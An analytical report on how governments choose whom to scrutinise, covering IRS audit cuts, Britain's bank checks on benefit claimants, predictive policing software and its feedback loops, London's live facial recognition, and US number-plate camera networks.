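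The expansion was brief. Audit and collection staff at the IRS fell by more than a third, from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026. The agency lost about 33% of its revenue agents, who audit individuals and businesses, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. The extra enforcement money ran out in December 2025, and the agency expected to spend 29% less on enforcement in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025.

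In fiscal 2025 the IRS began about 43,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 and 264,000 of people below that level. High earners' share of new audits was 14%, compared with 15% in 2024, so the cuts had not yet pushed the agency back towards low earners. The extra tax that the IRS demanded suggests that they might. Demands after in-person audits fell from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while demands after postal audits rose to $7.7 billion in 2025.

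The IRS began 6,709 audits of partnerships in fiscal 2023 and 1,589 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 76%. Many wealthy people use partnerships to hold businesses and investments. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) links the drop to the loss of auditors, but most of the drop came in fiscal 2024, before the job cuts. The inspector general also blamed a reorganisation, staff moves and delays in training.

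Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS, told lawmakers in 2026 that technology was helping the agency target audits more efficiently. That may be true, but the research on targets is a reason to ask what the technology finds efficiently. Better software can identify a suspicious partnership, but someone still has to examine the partnership's accounts.

Published audit rates lag several years behind these changes. The latest in the IRS's *Compliance presence* are for 2021 tax returns, because the agency can still open audits of later ones. It had audited 6.6% of people with incomes of at least $10 million and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million. For incomes between $1 and $25,000, *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a law firm's digest of official data, gives a recent rate of 0.4%. The IRS therefore audits the very rich far more often than the poor, but it is only about twice as likely to audit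 someone with an income of $1 million to $5 million as someone with $25,000 or less.

### Britain's bank checks on claimants

In Britain, Parliament chose benefit claimants as a target when it passed the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025. The Act lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, order banks to check accounts against the eligibility rules for certain benefits. The DWP can also order banks to deduct money from the accounts of people who owe the department money, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations*. The Act became law on 2 December 2025, and the power to order eligibility checks took effect two months later.

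Ministers said benefit fraud and error were costing about £10 billion a year. In a press release on the Bill, the government said the bank data would help it spot fraud and catch mistakes before claimants fell into debt. It also said the DWP would not share personal information, access people's accounts or see what they spent money on. A minister told the House of Commons that fraud against the public sector is "not a victimless crime", according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill*.

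The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the policy mass financial surveillance. Its *Briefing on the Public Authorities Fraud Error and Recovery Bill* (2025) argues that banks would have to search all accounts to find those linked to benefits, which could include the accounts of landlords and people who manage a claimant's money. It also warns of serious mistakes and of a "second-tier justice system for people on the poverty line". The group's *What do the Government's bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) reports that dozens of disability, anti-poverty and other groups opposed the powers, and that more than 240,000 people signed a petition against them.

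The government's promise not to share personal information covers what the DWP sends to banks, but critics object mainly to what banks must search for and send back. Mistakes are also a risk at this scale. If banks checked eight million accounts and wrongly reported 0.5% of them, 40,000 people would come under suspicion.

The problem is large, but the £10 billion includes honest mistakes as well as benefit fraud. Comparing it with tax evasion alone would make claimants look worse than taxpayers, whose mistakes also cost the government money. A fair comparison would count fraud and error for both groups.

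The Act creates no comparable powers for unpaid tax. It gives the DWP powers over benefits, and gives the Public Sector Fraud Authority, a separate government body, powers over fraud outside both tax and social security. Taxpayers can still face financial checks, because the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, already has powers to obtain information from banks. But the Act extends routine checks to people because they receive benefits, whether or not anyone suspects them.

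Like an audit by letter, a bank check costs the agency little per person, which makes it attractive whether more money is lost through benefits or through unpaid tax. The Act provides for an independent review of the checks, which could show how many accounts banks reported, how many of those reports were wrong and how much money the DWP recovered. To find out whether Britain has chosen the right target, someone would also have to measure how much unpaid tax the same spending could recover.

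## How predictive policing decides where and at whom police look

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast crime. Place-based systems rank small areas by how likely crime is there, and person-based systems rank people by how likely they are to commit or suffer violence. As with tax audits, someone has to choose what to look for. Fraud was one of the most commonly reported crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, but the city's software predicted only burglary, robbery, assault, car theft and gun crime, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

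Place-based software in the United States has mostly directed police towards poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Whether it treats these neighbourhoods worse than human planners do is less clear. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, the ethnic mix of arrests was about the same whether the software or police analysts chose where to patrol. The best-known list of people, in Chicago, had no detectable effect on whether those listed became victims of shootings.

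### From crime records to a patrol map

PredPol, which became Geolitica in 2021, was one of the first and most widely used place-based systems. Academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted its algorithm from one that predicts earthquake aftershocks. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, and the effect then fades. For each square on a map, the model estimates the number of crimes to expect per day:

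*λ* = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θ* × *ω* × e^(−*ω* × *d*)

*μ* is the square's usual daily rate, *θ* is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, *ω* is how fast the effect fades, and *d* is the number of days since the past crime. If *μ* is 0.01, or one burglary every hundred days, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1, the expected rate the day after a burglary is 0.028, nearly three times the usual level. A month later it has fallen to 0.011.

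CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime programmes, describes how this worked in Los Angeles. Every hour, the software copied the date, time, address and type of each reported crime from police records. At four each morning, it updated the model using the previous 365 days of data and ranked squares 150 metres wide. Before each shift, a commander gave officers a printed map of the 20 highest-ranked squares, where they were to spend any spare time during the shift. Officers logged each arrival and departure on their car's computer.

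The model has no information about race or income. It also has no information about unrecorded crimes, so it cannot distinguish a place with a lot of crime from one where police and residents record a lot of it.

### How patrols can distort the records

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but North starts with 60 recorded crimes and South with 40. The police have ten patrol shifts a week, and an officer finds one crime per shift in either district. If the police send every shift to the district with more recorded crimes, North gains ten records a week and South gains none. After 50 weeks, North has 560 recorded crimes and South still has 40, so the police seem to have been right about North.

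The result depends on how the police allocate patrols and which crimes they count. In the table, residents of each district report another 30 crimes a week that patrols don't see.

| Where patrols go | What the police add to the records | North's share of records after 50 weeks | North's share of patrols by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | Crimes found by patrols | 93% | 100% |
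| All to the district with more records | Patrol finds and residents' reports | 57% | 100% |
| In proportion to records | Crimes found by patrols | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to records | Patrol finds and residents' reports | 50% | 50% |
| In proportion to records | Patrol finds, corrected for patrol time | 53% | 53% |

Residents' reports make the records much more accurate. But if every patrol goes to the district with more recorded crime, North still gets all of them, even when its lead over South is small.

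In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the version with proportional patrols as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in the other. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the area of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

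When the two areas have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share averages 60% and will usually settle between 50% and 70%. Even with unlimited time, the police would not learn that the areas have equal crime. When crime rates differ even slightly, such that an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second area.

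Adding residents' reports weakens this drift. If both districts have the same amount of crime, the equations then lead to an even split of patrols, but if one has more crime, it still gets more than its proportional share. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. With six shifts in North and four in South, the police would find six crimes in North and four in South. They would discard 60% of North's and 40% of South's, leaving an average of 2.4 in each. The starting gap then matters less every week. But this works only if some patrols go to both districts, because it's impossible to correct for patrol time in a place that officers never visit.

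The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, patrols may deter crime, which would reduce the records in heavily patrolled areas and counteract the loop. Second, residents report crime unevenly. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites federal figures showing that less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022 were reported to the police, and an earlier finding that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to report them. Software that uses only residents' reports could therefore still overstate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods.

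### Simulated patrols in Oakland

The loop is most dangerous with crimes that police find mainly by looking for them, such as drug possession. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by applying a national health survey to a simulated population of the city, then compared this estimate with the records. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere.

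Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm gave an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already chosen.

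Some critics questioned whether people's homes were a good guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from a human rights research group, replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that the loop would appear even with accurate starting data. The second point is right if patrols find extra crime and police record it, but the simulation assumes both. PredPol's makers also said that police should not use the software for drug offences, but some did. The software made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, according to The Markup (2021).

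### Where the software sent police

The non-profit newsroom The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo obtained real predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million predictions, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and compared the most-targeted 5% of neighbourhoods in each jurisdiction with the rest.

In 25 of the 38 places, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. They had a larger share of white residents in only eight places. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted neighbourhoods in 27 places. The links were weaker across all neighbourhoods, where the number of predictions had a typical correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of the population and 0.27 with households earning less than $45,000.

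In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted 3,276 assaults at one public housing complex in under two years. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said Jacksonville had received repeat predictions because it had set up too many shifts.

PredPol's chief executive called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete", partly because they included test reports that the company had generated after some departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the periods when departments said they used it. The chief executive also said that any extra predictions in these areas were due to residents reporting more crime. The Markup's data are good evidence of unequal exposure to predictions, but they can't establish whether that explanation is correct. Showing that the software exaggerated differences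 in crime would require an independent measure of crime in each neighbourhood.

A study of Indianapolis led by one of PredPol's founders found that the software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the software's predictions somewhat less accurate. The company did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The strength of that argument depends on whether patrols protect people there or mostly lead to more stops.

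### Whether the predictions come true

Checking accuracy is difficult because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. Plainfield offered an unusual chance to check because its police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. The Markup compared 23,631 predictions with crime reports from ten months of 2018. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime of the predicted type, time and place.

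This success rate is low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched one prediction, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a more useful measure. The Markup called the software's performance slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not report how many crimes would have fallen in randomly placed boxes.

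Officers may not learn much from such a map. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The strongest evidence in the software's favour comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Between November 2011 and January 2013, researchers randomly chose each day whether officers got a map made by the algorithm or one made by a police analyst. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know which they had. Both were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

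Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when analysts chose the boxes on the maps with arrests on days when an algorithm did. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions were no higher on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 to 326 after adjusting for the number of days. Recorded crime was also about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes, so arrests per crime were similar or lower.

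Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, but random assignment makes the comparison much more credible than one between cities that did and didn't buy the software. The experiment tests a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because it compared the algorithm with analysts who studied the same department's crime reports. If both sent too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, the experiment would show no difference between them.

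The study also had little chance of detecting a feedback loop. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so a crime that officers found on one of the algorithm's days could influence the analyst's map later in the week. The software relied on reported property crime, where the loop should be weakest. Brantingham and colleagues say their conclusion may not hold if police use the method for offences that depend more on officers' discretion.

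Arrests made up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, which numbered about 1.5 million a year. The researchers had no data on stops or searches that did not lead to an arrest. They thought it unlikely that these had increased while arrests stayed the same, but could not rule it out.

Finally, too few arrests took place inside the boxes to rule out a moderate effect. In the Southwest division, where most of these arrests took place, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so the true effect could be zero or much larger than six points.

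The benefits are uncertain as well. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising" and treats the algorithm as more effective than the analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to show that. An earlier experiment elsewhere found that predictive maps reduced property crime no more than the usual hot-spot maps.

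### Chicago's list of people

A place-based system sends officers to an area and leaves them to decide whom to stop there, while a person-based system gives them names. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a police list of those most likely to be involved in violence.

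*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the list. The model counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person, and gave more weight to recent arrests. Each police district was to receive its 20 highest-scoring people, plus anyone above a certain score. Headquarters then adjusted the selection using its own intelligence, producing a list of 426 names.

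Commanders received little guidance on what to do with the names. Most told officers to contact the people on the list, either by visiting them or when they happened to see them. In over two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list.

Saunders and colleagues compared the listed people with others who had similar risk scores and arrest histories. The listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide in the following year, but the police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. But the police had not chosen the names at random, so they may also have listed people they already suspected.

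The model identified people in unusual danger. But even someone at very high risk of homicide may have a yearly risk of only about 1%, so a list of likely victims or killers will consist mostly of people who become neither. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a method that finds six future killers in every 100,000 people instead of one, a 500% improvement. The police would still have to work with all 100,000 people to reach those six.

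Later versions scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had scores by July 2018. The model scored people with a single arrest for a non-violent offence, but not gunshot victims with no arrests. It counted arrests even if a court later acquitted the person. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest.

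The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some commanders misunderstood them. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, although only 16% were confirmed members in police data. Chicago closed the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

Police can also use predictions to offer help. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues describe a Chicago programme that used an algorithm and human referrals to find men at high risk and offer them an 18-month job with therapy. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. At that level of risk, a wrong prediction does little harm if it brings a man a job offer, but much more if it brings him extra police attention.

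### Abandoned systems and new plans

In California, Oakland turned down the predictive policing software PredPol, and Richmond and Milpitas cancelled their contracts for it. Los Angeles and Plainfield also stopped using it. Plainfield had paid $20,500 for the first year, and a police captain there said he didn't think officers had used the software much, "if at all". Predictive policing had once seemed likely to become routine in the United States. In a 2014 survey cited by Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38% of police departments said they already used it, and 70% expected to introduce it within two to five years.

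In 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica, the best-known brand in predictive policing, would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, a company best known for gunshot detection, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had acquired a rival prediction product, HunchLab, in 2018. Geolitica's closure therefore doesn't mean that American police have stopped using software to plan patrols.

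Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to assess places and 11 to assess individuals. It argued that the tools relied on records shaped by racially biased policing and should be banned. In a June 2026 report on risk profiling, Amnesty International extended that demand to all countries. Its objection to targeting people because they resemble others applies strongly to Chicago's first model, in which a person's score depended on what had happened to people he knew. The objection applies less to a map of recent burglaries, although people may also attract suspicion because they live in a marked area.

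In August 2025 the British government announced an initial £4 million for an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales, which it wanted in operation by 2030. The map was meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to predict where crimes such as knife attacks were likely. Ministers said this would help police act before people got hurt.

The police case for prediction is strongest when it forecasts places rather than people. Crime clusters in a small number of streets, and CrimeSolutions rates extra patrols in these hot spots as effective at reducing crime overall. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias. But an ordinary map of past crimes may provide much of the same benefit. A useful trial of the British system would compare it with such a map and count stops and searches as well as arrests.

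## How facial recognition and number-plate networks select people

Police use crime forecasts to decide where to look, and facial recognition and number-plate readers to find particular people. By the police's own count, London's live facial recognition cameras rarely mistake one person for another. But police use the cameras far more in some boroughs than in others, and stop hundreds of people a year without taking further action. The wrongful arrests documented in Britain come mainly from using facial recognition software to search stored photographs for a suspect. In the United States, number-plate networks record every passing car, and officers have searched them to investigate loud music and to follow former partners.

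### From a face to a stop

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) describes how it works. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology, but much of the paper's material comes from the Met's own policies and figures.

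A senior officer, normally a superintendent, authorises each deployment of facial recognition cameras. Most deployments take place in a "hotspot", an area a few hundred metres across where police judge that crime, or the rise in crime, ranks in the top quarter for the district. Officers then set up cameras on a van or a lamp post and load a watchlist, which they must compile no more than 24 hours beforehand and delete afterwards. The watchlist can include people wanted by the courts, sex offenders under supervision and people subject to court orders.

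As people walk past a camera, software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with those of everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score is above the threshold the police have set, an officer nearby receives an alert, looks at the two images and decides whether to stop the person.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more wanted people. Suppose 20 wanted people walk past in a crowd of 10,000. With a low threshold, the software might pick out 16 of them, along with 30 people who aren't on the list. With a high threshold, it might pick out 10 of them and nobody else.

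The software, the watchlist and the location of the cameras can each cause unequal treatment, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a police force with perfectly accurate software could still put too many people from one group on its watchlist, or scan one neighbourhood every week and another once a year.

### Whom the software recognises

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to test its facial recognition cameras while they were in use. Wilding and Booth describe the study in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It was better at identifying men than women, and significantly better with Black participants than others.

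Better recognition of Black people does no direct harm to anyone who isn't on a watchlist, but it makes a wanted Black person more likely to be caught than a wanted white person who walks down the same street.

The system also misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that error rates differ by race, but six cases are far too few to show by how much.

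The National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, tested the same technology separately and found that the system matched Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Essex Police paused its deployments, worked with the supplier on the software, and has since revised its procedures. It says it is confident that it can resume deployments.

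The Met uses software from the Japanese company NEC, so the Essex results may not apply in London. The laboratory found a substantial improvement in the Met's system in 2023, and the force says the tests showed it was balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. Pete Fussey, a researcher who had observed the Met's early trials, replied that there was too little data to claim that it was unbiased (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*).

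The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the cameras captured more than 3 million faces in 2025 and triggered 12 false alerts, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. That is about one false alert for every 250,000 faces. He said police arrested none of the people misidentified.

In the year to September 2025, eight of the Met's ten false facial recognition alerts were for Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, about three times their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time.

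Facial recognition software that is equally accurate for everyone will still tend to produce more false alerts for a group with more people on the watchlist, because a false alert requires somebody on the list who looks similar to the person scanned.

### Who is on the watchlist

The Met has said it tailors each watchlist to the purpose and location of the deployment. Garbett found that nearly every list was longer than the one before, which suggests the force keeps adding names to a standard list. At one deployment in July 2024, the list contained nearly 50 people for every face the cameras scanned.

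The lists also include children. Figures given to the newsroom Liberty Investigates showed an average of 105 under-18s on each Met watchlist, and police forces had listed children as young as 12.

Like the crime records behind predictive policing, a watchlist reflects earlier decisions about whom to arrest, charge and supervise. Some people are subject to court orders that predate widespread facial recognition. Garbett points out that whoever imposed these orders may not have expected them to be enforced with cameras.

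### Where the cameras go

The Met deployed live facial recognition 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. Every London borough has had at least one deployment since 2020, but some have had far more than others.

| Borough | Deployments since 2020 | Deployments per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Westminster | 75 | 36.7 |
| Croydon | 55 | 14.1 |
| Newham | 35 | 10.0 |
| Lambeth | 8 | 2.5 |
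| Bromley | 3 | 0.9 |
| Barnet | 1 | 0.3 |

Westminster's rate overstates its residents' exposure, because the borough includes much of the West End and many of the people scanned there are visitors. Croydon and Bromley are a better comparison, since they are neighbouring boroughs in outer London. Croydon has had about 15 times as many deployments per resident as Bromley.

In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments (63%) were in wards where the white share of the population was below the London average. This suggests the cameras are more common in ethnically mixed areas, but the figure doesn't account for how many wards fall below the average, and the people walking past a station or shopping centre may not live nearby.

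The Met says it sends cameras where crime is high, in defence of its deployments. Garbett says the force told her that arrests made with the cameras don't count towards an area's crime rate. If so, the Met has avoided the simplest form of feedback loop, in which each deployment helps to justify the next. But earlier patrols can still affect the crime figures, and the policy lets officers rely on "operational experience" when they choose a hotspot.

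Local objections have had little effect. Newham's council voted in January 2023 to oppose facial recognition in the borough, and the Metropolitan Police has used it there 31 times since.

### Why so few false alerts lead to so many stops

In 2025 the Met's cameras led to 1,130 arrests, about one for every 2,700 faces scanned. The rate was almost the same in a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, where more than 470,000 people passed by and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

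Police also stopped 925 people in 2025 without taking further action. False alerts could account for only about a dozen of these stops. Most of the others presumably involved people who were on the watchlist but whom police had no reason to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had breached their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 stops might count as successful matches, and some people will think such checks worthwhile, but the false-alert rate does not count them.

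The software's accuracy rate doesn't show how often police scan each community. Suppose police scan 500,000 faces a year in one borough and 50,000 in another of the same size. At London's 2025 rates, the first borough would have two false alerts, about 190 arrests and about 150 stops without further action each year. The second would have one false alert every five years, and about 19 arrests and 15 stops without further action each year. The software would be equally accurate in both boroughs, but people in the first would face ten times as many stops.

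People who are stopped may get no record of the stop. When Garbett asked whether they could have one, for instance to explain being late for work, the mayor replied that police don't have to make a record.

Scanning faces at a demonstration could deter people from attending. Rowley told the London Assembly in November 2025 that the Met had not yet used live facial recognition at a protest. He was nervous about this chilling effect, but would not rule out using the technology at a violent protest that many wanted people were likely to attend.

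### Searching stored photographs

In a retrospective search, police start with an image of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera or social media, and look for similar faces in a database. British forces now make more than 25,000 such searches a month on the police national database, according to Wilding, compared with 3,360 in all of 2014. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, taken after arrests.

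Searching a larger database tends to produce more false matches. If software wrongly matched one in a million pairs of faces, a search of 19 million photographs would produce about 19 wrong suspects, even if the culprit's picture wasn't there. Investigators then have to choose among people the software selected because they look like the culprit.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect, another South Asian man, and laughed at how little they looked alike. His photograph was in the database because police had mistaken him for a suspect in 2021, after he was attacked on a night out, and released him without charge.

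Thames Valley Police accepted that bias in the software might have contributed to the arrest. It denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves. The officers' review did not correct the error.

South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested in a stalking case. He was 32nd on the software's list of possible matches. Solicitors are working on other claims, but nobody knows how many people police have wrongly questioned after a search, since suspects may never learn how officers identified them.

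A court ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they had released without charge. In 2021 the biometrics commissioner, who oversees police use of such data, found that forces still kept the vast majority of custody images indefinitely. A person arrested by mistake can therefore remain a potential match for years.

Tests have repeatedly shown that lower facial recognition thresholds produce more false matches for women and people of colour. Wilding reports that police forces knew this but lobbied to keep using a low threshold because it generated more leads. The Home Office says that a new algorithm it has tested is highly accurate and unbiased, and that forces will be able to use it from 2027.

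### The case for using it

Police argue that live facial recognition finds wanted people who would otherwise take much longer to trace. The Met reports 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including those of 100 sex offenders, and says 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. Rowley has argued that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

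The arrests are a benefit, but it is unclear how many the police would have made anyway. Wilding found that theft was the most common offence, although police have also caught people wanted for rape, kidnap and domestic abuse. The crimes that feature in press releases do not account for most of the arrests.

The Home Office says overall crime in the Croydon trial area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, though other causes could have contributed. Wilding examined earlier figures and found that crime had risen in one of the places next to the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards.

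A police witness told the High Court that, based on officers' hours, an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9% more. That calculation left out the cost of the technology and the seriousness of the offences.

In *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, the legal scholar Asress Gikay (2026) argues that bans and moratoria on facial recognition would take away a useful tool and prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs. Gikay favours stricter safeguards for riskier uses. Some offences would be too minor to justify facial recognition, an independent body would have to approve the most sensitive deployments, and people harmed by the technology would have a single place to complain.

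The Essex study supports Gikay's point about evidence because the academics tested cameras in real use. But real use produces good evidence only if the police collect it. The Met deployed its cameras more than 400 times in 2024 and 2025 without recording the cost of the operations. A limited trial with comparison areas and published figures for costs and stops would answer more of the open questions than a rapid national expansion.

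### The High Court ruling and the promised law

In February 2024 the Met's facial recognition cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black anti-knife-crime campaigner, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers held him for 20 to 30 minutes near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to the High Court. They argued that its policy breached European human rights law by giving officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

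The court rejected their case in 2026, holding that the policy's list of permitted uses, its detailed rules for watchlists and the role of senior officers were enough to make it lawful. The ruling is weaker evidence on racial bias, because the judges said they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds" and did not find that the cameras treat everyone equally.

England and Wales do not yet have a law written specifically for police facial recognition, but the government promised one on 4 November 2026. Police could use the technology only when they believed wanted people could be in the area, and independent testers would have to check it for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework will also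 cover other public bodies.

The government has not settled important details of the plan. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define a necessary and proportionate use, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The new rules are to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament as of 17 November.

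Police are expanding their use of the technology in the meantime. The government is paying to triple the number of camera vans, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. A hundred Met officers are also testing handheld devices that can scan faces, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). By the time Parliament debates the rules, the system may be much larger than the one the High Court considered.

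### Number-plate networks in the United States

London's Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the facial data of people who aren't on its watchlist. American number-plate networks keep a record of every car that passes a camera, so officers can decide later whom to look for. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, provides cameras to thousands of police agencies. Its cameras photograph each vehicle and record the plate, make, model, colour and other visible features, along with the time and place.

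Flock encourages agencies to share these records, and many let police across the country search them. The digital rights group EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Officers often searched thousands of local networks at once, even when they had no reason to think the car had left the area. Officers can also search without a plate number. For example, police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, in connection with a protest.

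Supporters value the networks for finding stolen cars, missing people and violent suspects, but officers have also used them for many other purposes. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, called them an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool" even as he imposed new restrictions.

More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, a tiny fraction of the 12 million total. Some agencies gave no reason except the word "protest", while a few were investigating threats against demonstrators. The true number of protest-related searches is probably higher, because about a fifth of all searches had only a vague explanation, such as "investigation". Federal immigration officers have also obtained data through local police.

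School police in Buford, Georgia, searched a number-plate network more than 375 times between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the school district. EFF found that these checks made up over half of all their searches. The schools defended the checks as a way to prevent residency fraud. Elsewhere, 26 agencies searched the network over noise complaints, and several used it for background checks on job applicants. In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping terms for Romani people in their searches, many of which mentioned no suspected crime.

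Some officers have used the cameras for personal reasons. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches, frequently by men tracking current or former partners. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents involving number-plate readers. In one, a Texas sheriff's deputy acting at the request of a woman's abusive partner searched 83,000 cameras for her after she had allegedly had an abortion. The list mixes proven misconduct with allegations and technical errors, and the institute is suing two cities over such cameras. But several cases came to light only because reporters noticed odd patterns in search logs, so many others may have gone unnoticed.

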